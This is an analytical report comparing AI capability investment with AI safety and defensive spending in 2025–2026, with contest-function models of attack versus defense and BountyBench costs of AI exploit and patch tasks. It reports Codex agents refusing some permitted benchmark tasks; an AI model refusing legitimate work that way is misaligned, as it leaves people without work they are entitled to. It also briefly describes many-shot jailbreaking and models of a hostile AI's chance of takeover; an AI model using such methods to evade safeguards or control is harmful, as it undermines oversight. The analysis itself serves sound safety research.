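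Total lab spending is a suitable measure when the concern is misuse, because criminals can use a model only if someone has trained it and is running it, and the total includes both costs. However, it leaves out much of the computing that criminals might use to run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Spending on computing for research and training is the closest counterpart to spending on AI safety research, since both fund work on future models. A fair comparison has to count the labs' own safety research as defensive rather than capability spending, and include researchers' salaries on both sides or on neither.

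## How are the ratios computed, and which ones hold up?

The middle estimates for 2026 range from 80 cents to about $450 of AI investment for each dollar spent on defensive technology. The low figure is two labs' spending on research computing divided by a defensive total that includes commercial security products. The high figure is four technology companies' capital spending divided by philanthropic grants for AI safety. The 2026 figures don't support the best-known published ratios, 2,000 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, which are far higher. A published ratio of 100 or 150 to 1 has a sounder basis, because it counts the safety work that labs do themselves.

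### Ten thousand to one

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page last updated in December 2025, credits the 10,000-to-1 ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. According to the page, companies spend more than $100 billion on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-like AI, while the public sector spends about $10 million on safety research. Dividing $100 billion by $10 million gives 10,000.

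The $100 billion may come from a 2023 Senate hearing, where Russell said he had seen figures of roughly $10 billion a month going into AGI startups, as FedScoop reported. That is $120 billion a year. The $10 million is harder to trace. It covers only public money, which fits Russell's remarks at a United Nations event in 2024. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he called the resources of academia and government a drop in the bucket and wanted companies to do more safety research.

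The wiki puts total AI safety funding at $250 million to $400 million a year, which makes the ratio between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. Counting only the government programs it lists, which total about $160 million, the ratio is 625 to 1. Its summary nevertheless uses "10,000 to 1" as if it covered all spending on AI safety, and most people who hear that ratio will assume it does. It may instead compare companies' spending with the budget of a single agency, since the only government program the wiki lists at $10 million is the American safety institute.

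A ratio of 10,000 to 1 is impossible in 2026, even with capital expenditure as the numerator. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital expenditure of about $730 billion, based on the midpoint of their forecasts. For that to be 10,000 times what the world spends on AI safety, the world would have to spend $73 million, which is less than the $82 million budget of Britain's AI Security Institute alone. If the denominator includes only governments' $153 million for AI safety and AI-based defenses, the ratio is still about 4,800 to 1.

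### Two thousand to one

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, said in a podcast interview that Russell had estimated a 2,000-to-1 gap between the money for making AI more powerful and the money for making it "controllable, aligned, or safe", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). Harris didn't give either sum or a year, and Russell doesn't seem to have made public any calculation that produces the ratio.

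*Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), bigdegenenergy's summary of a podcast with Russell, reports that he put investment in AGI at potentially $500 billion in 2024. Dividing that by 2,000 gives $250 million for safety, the bottom of the wiki's range. The ratio may have been computed this way, but the match could be a coincidence, since $100 billion divided by $50 million is also 2,000.

The $500 billion also looks too high for one year. A year later, the nine companies that TrendForce tracked had capital spending of only about $465 billion, not all of it for AI. The $500 billion figure may include spending planned for later years.

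If the reconstruction is right, the two ratios credited to Russell don't show that the gap narrowed. From the first ratio to the second, investment rises fivefold, from $100 billion to $500 billion, and safety spending rises 25-fold, from $10 million to $250 million. Most of the rise in safety spending would come from counting all safety research instead of only the publicly funded part.

If the four companies' capex in 2026 were 2,000 times the world's spending on AI safety, that spending would be $365 million. Coefficient Giving committed nearly that much to its AI work in August alone.

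### One hundred to one

People have been quoting a ratio of about 100 to 1 since at least 2017. In the forum discussion *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*, a commenter put funding for AI research at "something like 100 times" the funding for AI safety research. The commenter thought it would be weird to spend only 1 percent of a project's effort on making sure it does what it should, but gave no funding figures to support the ratio.

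The current version does have inputs. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a ratio of roughly 100 to 150 and builds its safety total from four annual estimates for 2025:

- $400 million to $700 million inside the frontier labs
- $150 million to $250 million from philanthropies
- $100 million to $200 million from governments
- $50 million to $100 million in universities

These add up to $700 million to $1.25 billion. Dividing $100 billion by that range gives 80 to 143, so the published ratio of 100 to 150 is a little too high for its inputs. The wiki says capability investment "exceeds" $100 billion, but no single larger figure produces exactly the published range either. $125 billion, for example, gives 100 to 179.

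The labs' own work affects the ratio most. Without it, the ratio would be 182 to 333. The wiki estimates the labs' spending partly from the published sizes of their safety teams, which is a weak method but better than assuming they spend nothing.

The $100 billion numerator is the weaker half of this calculation because the wiki doesn't define it. In 2025, the two largest independent labs spent about $12 billion on research computing, investors put $259 billion into AI companies, and TrendForce's nine companies had $465 billion of capex. The numerator doesn't match any of these figures. It is closest to the $131.5 billion that venture investors put into AI startups in 2024, according to the EA Crux Project.

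### Two other published ranges

Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range from 200:1 to 1,200:1 and warns that the ratio depends on how one counts. Comparisons with capex produce roughly that range for 2026. The four companies' capex is about 200 times all AI safety spending, including work inside the labs. The nine companies' capex is about 1,000 times what philanthropies will pay out, rather than promise, for AI safety.

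Another range, 3,000 to 15,000, comes from the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The post divides the amount the economist Charles I. Jones thinks the United States should spend on AI safety by actual spending in 2024, which it puts at just over $100 million. The result isn't a ratio of capability to safety spending, because the calculation doesn't include AI companies' budgets. The $100 million is also too low, since Coefficient alone committed $168 million to AI in 2024.

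### The ratios for 2026

The table shows three measures of capability investment, each divided by defensive spending under four definitions. Each row adds one kind of spending to the row above. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Defense includes | Lab research computing (44) | Venture investment (304) | Four companies' capex (730) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic AI safety (1.632) | 44 ÷ 1.632 = 27 | 304 ÷ 1.632 = 186 | 730 ÷ 1.632 = 447 |
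| Plus government AI safety (0.153) | 44 ÷ 1.785 = 25 | 304 ÷ 1.785 = 170 | 730 ÷ 1.785 = 409 |
| Plus labs' own safety work (1.8) | 44 ÷ 3.585 = 12 | 304 ÷ 3.585 = 85 | 730 ÷ 3.585 = 204 |
| Plus commercial AI security (51.3) | 44 ÷ 54.885 = 0.8 | 304 ÷ 54.885 = 5.5 | 730 ÷ 54.885 = 13 |

Only about the first digit of each result is meaningful. Between the low and high estimates of safety spending, the 12 in the third row ranges from 8 to 22, and the 447 in the first row ranges from about 350 to 790. The venture column is too low for a full year because it covers only the first quarter and Anthropic's May round.

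Government spending hardly affects the ratios. Doubling it would lower the second row's ratio only from 409 to 377. Adding the labs' own safety work cuts every ratio in half, so a comparison that leaves it out overstates the gap by about a factor of two. Adding commercial security cuts the ratios by another factor of 15.

The 0.8 in the bottom row is the least meaningful number in the table. It compares what customers worldwide pay for AI security with what two companies spend on computing for research. The two sums are almost unrelated, so the ratio is poor evidence that defense gets more money than capability.

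The 12 deserves the most attention, because both sides of it pay mainly for work on future models. It has three flaws:

- The $44 billion already contains roughly $1.1 billion of safety computing at OpenAI and Anthropic. Moving that out of the numerator leaves $42.9 billion, and the ratio still rounds to 12.
- Safety spending includes salaries, but the $44 billion doesn't. Anthropic's research and development costs in the first half of 2026 were about 1.6 times the estimated cost of its research computing. Applying the same markup to both labs raises the numerator to $72 billion and the ratio to 20.
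- The numerator covers two labs, while the estimate of safety work also includes Google DeepMind and some staff at xAI. Research computing at the five largest labs may cost $90 billion, which would make the ratio 25.

Correcting the last two together would push the ratio higher still, to about 40, although the $90 billion is probably an overestimate.

### Comparing like with like

Some comparisons avoid these mismatches because one organization estimated both figures in the same way. Gartner forecast that customers worldwide would spend $2,596 billion on AI in 2026, including $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity. That is about $51 of total AI spending for every dollar spent on AI cybersecurity, or about $50 if the total excludes AI cybersecurity.

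This ratio covers only cyber defense, and the larger number includes much more than spending to make AI more capable. For example, Gartner's total includes what a company pays consultants to install a chatbot. The 51 measures how much buyers spend on protection compared with everything else they buy in AI, which is a reasonable comparison for hospitals and banks. It doesn't apply to alignment research because hardly anyone buys it.

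Anthropic's own figures give a much lower ratio, about 16 to 1. In one week of July 2026, safety used about 6 percent of the company's research computing, and everything else used the other 94 percent. Both figures measure computing power, so the ratio doesn't depend on the price of chips or how long they last.

However, a small change in the safety share changes the ratio a lot. The EA Crux Project says, without giving a source, that Anthropic allocates 5 to 8 percent to safety, which implies ratios from 19 down to about 12. Anthropic markets itself as the lab that takes safety most seriously, so its rivals probably have higher ratios.

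The estimate of labs' safety spending behind the 12 in the table is also based largely on Anthropic's 6 percent, so the 16 isn't independent confirmation of the 12.

### Errors that change the answer most

The next table shows how common errors change a ratio. Some examples are hypothetical, but all use figures already given. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Error | With the error | Without it | Changes the ratio by a factor of |
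|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a flow with a stock | Capex ÷ OpenAI Foundation's assets: 730 ÷ 167 = 4 | Capex ÷ its 2026 resilience grants: 730 ÷ 0.13 = 5,600 | 1,300 |
| Comparing a whole industry with part of a field | AGI investment ÷ public safety research: 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 | AGI investment ÷ all safety funding: 100 ÷ 0.25 to 0.4 = 250 to 400 | 25 to 40 |
| Putting dual-use spending on one side | Lab research ÷ defense with commercial security: 44 ÷ 54.885 = 0.8 | Lab research ÷ AI safety: 44 ÷ 3.585 = 12 | 15 |
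| Treating promises as yearly payments | Anthropic's commitments ÷ philanthropic AI safety: 895 ÷ 1.632 = 548 | The part due within a year ÷ the same: 69.8 ÷ 1.632 = 43 | 13 |
| Mixing years | 2026 capex ÷ 2025 grants: 730 ÷ 0.567 = 1,287 | 2026 capex ÷ 2026 grants: 730 ÷ 1.632 = 447 | 3 |

These errors skew the ratios in both directions. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's assets makes defensive spending look larger relative to capability investment, while counting Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments makes it look smaller.

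Counting promised money distorts the defensive side too. The low estimate of philanthropic AI safety spending in 2026, $920 million, is closer to what recipients could use during the year. The four companies' capex is about 790 times that amount, rather than 447 times.

Dual use is harder to fix than the other errors because there may be no correct way to count it. An analyst could split the cost of training a model according to how customers use it, or leave out both that cost and the security sales. Counting the sales as defensive spending and the whole training cost as capability investment is hard to justify.

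Mixing years is another easy mistake, and it distorts the ratio more when the industry is growing faster. Companies publish forecasts for the coming year, while grant totals arrive months late. A writer in 2026 might reasonably take the latest figure for each side and divide TrendForce's $957 billion for 2026 by $403 million, the low estimate of what philanthropies paid out for AI safety in 2025. Although neither figure is invented, the result is almost 2,400, which is higher than Harris's ratio.

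### From 2025 to 2026

Whether the gap is widening depends on which kind of investment is compared with defensive spending. The ratios below use the same definitions in both years. TrendForce's nine companies replace the four American ones because the capex estimates for the nine cover both years.

| Comparison, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine companies' capex ÷ philanthropic AI safety | 465 ÷ 0.567 = 820 | 957 ÷ 1.632 = 586 |
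| Lab research computing ÷ philanthropic AI safety | 12 ÷ 0.567 = 21 | 44 ÷ 1.632 = 27 |
| All AI spending ÷ AI cybersecurity | 1,765 ÷ 25.9 = 68 | 2,596 ÷ 51.3 = 51 |

Philanthropic promises for AI safety nearly tripled while the nine companies' capex doubled, so the ratio of capex to philanthropy fell. The two labs' spending on research computing grew almost fourfold, so its ratio to philanthropy rose. Both gaps grew in dollar terms. The difference between the nine companies' capex and philanthropic AI safety spending rose from about $464 billion to $955 billion.

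If payments are counted instead of promises, both ratios move in the same directions as before, but the capex ratio falls less. On the low estimates, philanthropic AI safety spending rose from $403 million to $920 million. With those figures, the capex ratio falls from about 1,150 to 1,040, and the lab research ratio rises from 30 to 48. The fall in the capex ratio is therefore fragile, and it also depends heavily on Coefficient, which accounts for more than half of the increase in promised money.

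The rise in the ratio of lab research spending to defensive spending depends on assumptions about how the labs divide their computing. If Anthropic uses half of its computing for research in 2026 instead of two thirds, the two labs spend $39.5 billion on research and the ratio is 24, still above the 21 for 2025.

Venture investment was 456 times philanthropic AI safety spending in 2025. Because grants have grown, venture investment would have to reach about $745 billion in 2026 to keep that ratio. The deals counted so far total $304 billion, so it is too early to tell whether the ratio will rise or fall.

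Security spending is catching up in Gartner's figures, and the ratio falls again in its 2027 forecast, to about 41. Some of the growth may come from companies replacing older security products rather than buying more protection. No comparable series exists for labs' own safety work, and Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers only one week.

### Researchers and papers

Counting people gives lower ratios than comparing grants with capital spending. The EA Crux Project estimates that 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on governance and policy. It guesses that 30,000 to 100,000 people work on AI capability and puts the ratio at 50 to 100 capability researchers for each safety researcher. Dividing its headcounts gives 27 to 91, or 50 to 167 if only technical safety researchers are counted.

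The true ratio may be lower, because the count of 1,100 covers only organizations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organizations and leaves out many people in universities and large labs. The same wiki's page on safety spending has a broader count of 2,000 to 3,500 people, which lowers the ratio to between 9 and 50. The page extrapolates the number of capability researchers from company growth and conference attendance, and rates the data as low quality. One can reasonably conclude only that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by some tens to one.

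Olson's headcount for four labs has a firmer basis. It puts the safety share at 3.4 percent, or about 28 other employees for each person working full-time on safety. Many of those 28 sell products or handle contracts, so counting only researchers would give a lower ratio.

Headcount ratios are lower than spending ratios mainly because capital spending on AI buys chips and buildings, while safety grants pay mostly for people. A lab can double its computing budget without hiring anyone, which changes the spending ratio but not the headcount ratio. Headcount is also a worse measure of how much research gets done than it once was, because AI now does much of the work. Harris said in the interview from The Singju Post that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code.

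The trend in headcount is less encouraging than the trend in grants. The wiki's count of safety researchers rose from about 400 in 2022 to 650 in 2023 (up about 63 percent), 900 in 2024 (38 percent) and 1,100 in 2025 (22 percent). The wiki estimates that the number of capability researchers grew by 30 to 40 percent a year throughout. If so, the number of safety researchers grew faster in 2023, at roughly the same rate in 2024 and more slowly in 2025. The large grants of 2026 came too late to affect these figures.

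Counting publications gives a ratio of a similar order of magnitude. According to the wiki, 1 to 3 percent of AI papers concern safety, which means 32 to 99 other papers for each safety paper. But many of the others, such as papers on reading X-rays with an existing model or predicting crop yields, have little to do with making AI more powerful, so counting them makes the ratio too high. Labs also keep some of their most valuable capability research secret, which makes the ratio too low. Nobody has measured either effect.

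### Ratios worth quoting

Three of these ratios are useful in public argument if a sentence of explanation goes with each:

- About 16 to 1: In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 16 times as much research computing for other work as for safety, and other labs may give safety a smaller share.
- About 12 to 1: In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will spend about $12 on computing for research and training for every dollar that philanthropies, governments and labs devote to AI safety, but the labs' safety spending is a rough estimate, and including three more labs' research could double the ratio.
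- About 450 to 1: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will have about 450 times as much capital expenditure in 2026 as philanthropies promise for AI safety, but much of that hardware will serve customers for years, and the comparison leaves out safety work by governments and the labs themselves.

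## Can a spending ratio show whether defense keeps pace?

A spending ratio alone cannot show whether defense keeps pace. The outcome depends on how much AI investment ends up helping each side and how effective a dollar of defense is against a dollar of attack. For some threats, it also depends on the absolute size of both efforts. The ratio is most informative when the danger is an AI system that its developers can't control.

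The critics assume that a dollar is as productive when spent on defense as on offense, and that AI investment is spending on offense. Simple mathematical models show what happens when these assumptions are false.

### The contest function

Economists often describe a conflict with a contest function, which turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. In a simple version, the probability that defense succeeds is:

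**θD ÷ (θD + A)**

D is defensive effort, A is attacking effort, and θ is the effectiveness of a defensive dollar relative to an attacking one. If θ is 1 and both sides spend the same, defense succeeds half the time. If θ is 0.1, one attacking dollar offsets ten defensive ones. Defense then succeeds 9 percent of the time with equal spending, and defenders would have to spend 90 times as much as attackers to succeed 90 percent of the time.

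Predicting the outcome would therefore require an estimate of θ, even with exact figures for both sides' spending. The published ratios don't provide those figures, because they compare defensive spending with all AI investment rather than with attackers' spending.

θ can also change during the contest. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models cyberattacks with a contest function in which attackers' AI has two effects: it makes attacks stronger, and it makes existing defenses less effective, for example by helping attackers evade a detection system. Suppose defenses hold the chance of a break-in to 20 percent. With one set of invented numbers in Bono's formula, doubling the strength of the attack raises that chance to 33 percent. If the attackers' investment also halves the effectiveness of the defenses, the chance rises to 44 percent.

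How a company organizes its defense also matters, even if its budget stays the same. Its security analysts might divide their attention equally among ten systems. In Bono's model, if a warning on one system doesn't help protect the others, the attackers' relative advantage is ten times what it would be against a single system. If every warning helps protect all ten, the number of systems makes no difference.

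A large defensive budget may be a response to a serious threat, so it does not prove that defenders are safe. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, find that a defender may spend more than an attacker even without a special aversion to losses.

### A worked example

The shares and the value of θ in this example are invented.

1. Companies invest $730 billion in AI capability, and dedicated defense gets $1 billion. The headline ratio is 730 to 1.
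2. Two percent of the capability money, or $14.6 billion, ends up serving defense. Defenders have $15.6 billion in total.
3. Another 0.01 percent, or $0.073 billion, ends up serving attack.
4. Defenders therefore have about 214 times as much as attackers.
5. If θ is 0.001, one attacking dollar offsets $1,000 of defense. Defense succeeds with probability 0.0156 ÷ (0.0156 + 0.073), or about 18 percent.

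Defense still usually fails even though it has far more actual resources, which the headline ratio hides by making it look heavily outspent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Headline ratio | Defense succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 730 to 1 | 17.6% |
| Dedicated defense doubles | 365 to 1 | 18.5% |
| Capability investment doubles | 1,460 to 1 | 17.1% |
| Share serving attack rises to 0.1% | 730 to 1 | 2.1% |
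| θ rises to 0.01 | 730 to 1 | 68.1% |

Halving or doubling the headline ratio changes the result by less than one percentage point. The result is far more sensitive to θ and the attackers' share, neither of which affects the headline ratio.

The example treats general AI investment as a subsidy to both sides. A hospital and a thief who use the same model both benefit from research that investors have already paid for. Defense plausibly gets the larger subsidy because most users are not criminals, but the true shares are unknown. The shares may also depend on which skills developers teach their models. Thinking Machines Lab hypothesizes that sorting security alerts, detecting intruders and hardening software help defenders more, while exploiting flaws and evading detection help attackers more. If so, developers could change the shares without changing the total investment.

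The example may understate the importance of dedicated defense because it assumes that a dollar spent on defense deliberately protects people no better than a dollar of AI investment that happens to help. If the dedicated dollar protected people 100 times as well, defense would succeed 61 percent of the time, and doubling the dedicated budget would raise that to 75 percent. The case for more dedicated spending is therefore strongest where it buys protection that general AI investment doesn't provide.

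A single θ is also unrealistic, since software repair and vaccine research defend against very different attacks. Estimating θ requires evidence on what attack and defense cost in practice, which the next section examines.

### When both sides spend more

In the simple contest function, doubling both sides' effort doesn't change the result. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that real conflicts often don't work this way. They criticize a common definition under which the balance is 3 to 1 if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense. That definition assumes that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million.

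Their main example is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each side finds one flaw per unit of effort until it has found them all. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of zero days is:

**min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N**

The first part of the formula is the number of flaws attackers find, and the rest is the fraction that defenders have missed. The table applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws.

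| Flaws defenders find | Zero days if attackers make the same effort | Zero days if attackers make ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 25 | 19 | 75 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders put in equal effort, increasing that effort on both sides helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps defenders after that. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Later, defenders have already found nearly everything that attackers could find. The same spending ratio can therefore leave defenders badly exposed or nearly safe. Attackers who outspend defenders ten to one have a huge advantage when defenders find 10 flaws, but almost none when defenders find 90.

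Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where defenders with enough troops can cover the whole front. It arises when four conditions hold:

- Full protection of any one point stops an attack there.
- Defenders can eventually protect every point fully.
- Before they do, attackers can exploit the gaps.
- An attack fails overall if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it gets through at any of them.

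Missile defense probably violates the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way before they could fill the sky around a target. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles would score 2.5 hits on average, and 100 missiles would score 25. The ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same in both cases, but the ship fares worse as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result doesn't show that more spending on both sides would eventually favor biological defense.

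The software result also depends on the assumption that programmers introduce no new flaws during the search. If a company adds flaws faster than its defenders find them, defenders may never reach the favorable end of the table.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies this problem for AI systems that developers repeatedly test and repair. The developer will eventually block every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, each one always has at least some minimum chance of being found, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds of testing are enough to be 95 percent sure of complete protection. Doubling the chance of discovery cuts that to 496 rounds. With 10,000 possible attacks and the original 1 percent chance, the number rises only from 991 to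 1,221.

If the number of attacks keeps growing without limit, the guarantee is weaker. Defenders can eventually block any particular attack, but the system may still be unsafe at every moment, because an attacker needs only one attack that still works.

### How much should one company spend?

The best-known model of security budgets leaves out attackers' spending altogether. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider one company protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security, and let L be the damage multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The company's expected loss is then vL. Spending z dollars on security lowers v to S(z, v), and the company should choose the z that maximizes:

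**[v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

This means spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The families are v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive security spending is.

Suppose every attack would succeed without extra security (v = 1), L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. In the first family, the best budget is $100,000, or 25 percent of the expected loss. That budget still leaves a 50 percent chance of a successful attack, but reducing the chance further would cost more than it saved.

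In the second family, with the same α and L, the best budget is zero if v is below about 10 percent, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 70 percent, because it is too expensive to protect.

AI companies' budgets don't appear in the formula. They matter only if better AI makes attacks more common, more successful or more damaging, or changes how well security works. If AI investment doubled without any of those effects, the ratio of AI investment to defense spending would double, but the company's best security budget would stay the same.

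The 37 percent limit is not a general rule for defensive technology. Even for ordinary companies, it holds only for certain breach probability functions, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) reports that the researcher Jan Willemson challenged it. Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, whereas Bono finds that optimal spending is higher when the attacker responds to the defenses. Gordon and Loeb also say their model isn't meant for public assets or catastrophic losses, which rules out using it for engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI. A later section covers models built for AI risk.

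### Why the ratio might matter

In the worked example, 0.01 percent of capability spending counted as help for attackers. That share is far too low if the adversary is the AI system itself, because all the research that made the system capable also made it more dangerous.

Suppose attacking effort in the contest function is the $44 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic will spend on research computing in 2026, and defensive effort is the $3.6 billion that philanthropies, governments and labs will spend on AI safety. If θ is 1, defense succeeds only about 8 percent of the time. For defense to have a 90 percent chance of success, a dollar of safety work would have to be about 110 times as effective as a dollar of research computing.

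That might be achievable, because a good training method can make many later models safer, and researchers don't have to overpower a system that isn't resisting them. The contest function fits containing a hostile AI better than preventing hostility, so 8 percent is not a forecast. But capability spending makes the task harder. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of longer context windows, which let a model read more text at once but also allow "many-shot jailbreaking", in which an attacker includes many examples that steer the model past its safeguards. Capability research can also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving researchers less time to find a safety method that works.

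Human attackers benefit from general AI research too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier. A criminal who runs a model at home doesn't have to get past a company's monitoring. Defenders may therefore have only about a year to prepare once a new capability appears, and many will not use that time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense.

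The help may be especially unequal in biology. In his conversation with Buterin for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested that software owners can quickly patch a flaw that a machine finds, but nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness. Buterin replied that both sides could make sudden leaps. Wastewater tests that already look for Covid would detect a modified Covid virus much more easily than a newly designed pathogen, but much better air purification could slow the spread of many diseases at once. Advances in general AI could therefore raise or lower θ, depending on which side makes its leap first.

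A third concern is that defenses with broad benefits have too few buyers. Bono argues that companies spend too little on sharing warnings and too much on private protection, which partly just sends criminals to other targets. This economic argument goes beyond the formal model, but it explains how the world could spend $51 billion on AI cybersecurity and still lack important shared defenses. The amount spent on shared defenses is a better measure of the problem than its ratio to data center spending.

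### Why the ratio might mislead

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and can often use them first. Buterin imagines a free tool that finds every bug. Attackers would have it, but every programmer would run it before releasing code. Buterin thinks this could plausibly lead to software without bugs.

Garfinkel and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion for the long run. If automated tools let defenders find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear, the advantage would go decisively to defense. The short-run effect is unclear because more searching may help attackers first, as in the table, but automated tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps defenders. Bono adds a practical obstacle for defenders. A thief can use a flaw immediately, while a hospital must first check that the repair won't shut down its equipment.

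Copying also weakens the link between spending and protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that running another copy of a program often costs very little. Suppose developers spend $10 million on a software repair tool that a million organizations use. Another million users would add almost nothing to the total. An AI company that doubles its customers usually needs more chips, so its spending rises. Comparing the two budgets would therefore miss most of the growth in protection.

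Attackers can also copy their tools, and nobody can copy physical defenses such as air filters for free. But the cost of these defenses doesn't depend on the size of the AI industry either. In the same interview, Buterin said that many neglected measures against disease would require "maybe at most $5 billion of government money".

### What falling prices do

AI is also becoming much cheaper to use. In *The plunging price of thought*, a September report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, scanning that costs a defender $13 million this year would cost $1 million next year.

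*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Roodman and Bye (2026), gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model could score 75 percent at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for about four hundredths of a cent per question, a 750-fold drop. The average trend would give a drop of about 47-fold in 18 months.

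Other methods give very different rates of price decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated declines of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half per year in 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more text to reason through each problem.

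These findings can all be right because they measure different things. Roodman's 13-fold rate suits a defender with a fixed task, such as checking old software for familiar mistakes. Zhu's price per task is a better guide for a defender who must keep buying the newest models because attackers do.

Lower prices don't automatically favor defense, since attackers pay less too. In the simple contest function, making both sides' effort 13 times cheaper leaves the odds unchanged. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, it moves both sides down the table, which hurts defenders who have found only a few flaws and helps those who have found most of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favors is less useful than finding ways to push it further toward defense. Here, that means raising θ or getting defenders past the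 halfway point sooner.

### One weak domain

A world could have excellent defenses in most areas and still be in danger. In the interview, Wiblin raised the computer scientist Wei Dai's response to Buterin's first essay. Dai argued that AI will speed up progress in every technology, including any in which attack is easier than defense. Just one such technology might be enough to cause human extinction or destabilize the world.

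Buterin replied that one domain where offense dominates "by itself isn't a failure condition", because strong defenses elsewhere can compensate. He noted that cannons made castles obsolete, but said it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

The strength of Buterin's reply depends on whether an attacker must get through every defense or only one. If defense succeeds 90 percent of the time in each of three independent domains, an AI that must get through all three to take over has a 0.1 percent chance. If success in any one is enough and the AI tries all three, its chance is 27 percent. The reply is therefore convincing for a plan that needs several steps, such as hacking a laboratory before making a virus there. It is much weaker for someone who already has a deadly virus and only needs to release it, because secure software would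 not stop the infection from spreading.

A single ratio for all defensive spending hides this problem. Another $50 billion for AI cybersecurity would greatly improve the ratio without funding any vaccines.

Buterin also distinguishes where technology ends up from how the world gets there. Defense might win once all the relevant technologies exist, but a sudden advance could first break protections that people had relied on for decades.

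## What do attack and defense cost in practice?

In published tests, the computing for one AI attack or repair task has cost between about 13 cents and $429. At those prices, cyber defense is limited less by research money than by a shortage of people to check reported flaws and write repairs, and by the many organizations that don't install existing repairs. Money matters more for pandemic protection, because supplying masks and germ-killing lamps to each additional town costs nearly as much as supplying the first.

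Estimating θ, the effectiveness of a dollar spent on defense relative to one spent on attack, requires knowing the cost of an attack and the cost of stopping it on the same system. One benchmark comes close to providing both.

### Forty flaws with a price

Many companies pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for reporting a security flaw. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used these rewards to put a dollar value on the work of AI agents. They rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws, for which organizations had paid between $10 and $30,485. Eight agents then attempted three kinds of task, with up to three tries at each:

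- **Detect:** find a flaw without being told what it is.
- **Exploit:** use a full report of a known flaw to carry out an attack.
- **Patch:** use details of a known flaw to change the code so that the attack fails and the program still works.

The table shows computing costs for five of the agents. The costs appear to be totals for all 40 tasks, since some are higher than a single task could reach within the limits on text length.

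| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Rewards for patching | Cost of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% | $14,422 | $21 |
| OpenAI Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% | $14,152 | $45 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% | $3,216 | $298 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 | $82 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% | $11,285 | $66 |

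Whether a model did better at attack or defense depended on the software around it. The same Claude model was better at patching in Claude Code, a product for programmers, and better at attacking in a custom agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because coding products come with file-editing tools, which help more with repairs than with attacks. The Codex agents refused to proceed in 11 to 14 percent of cases, which may have lowered their attack scores.

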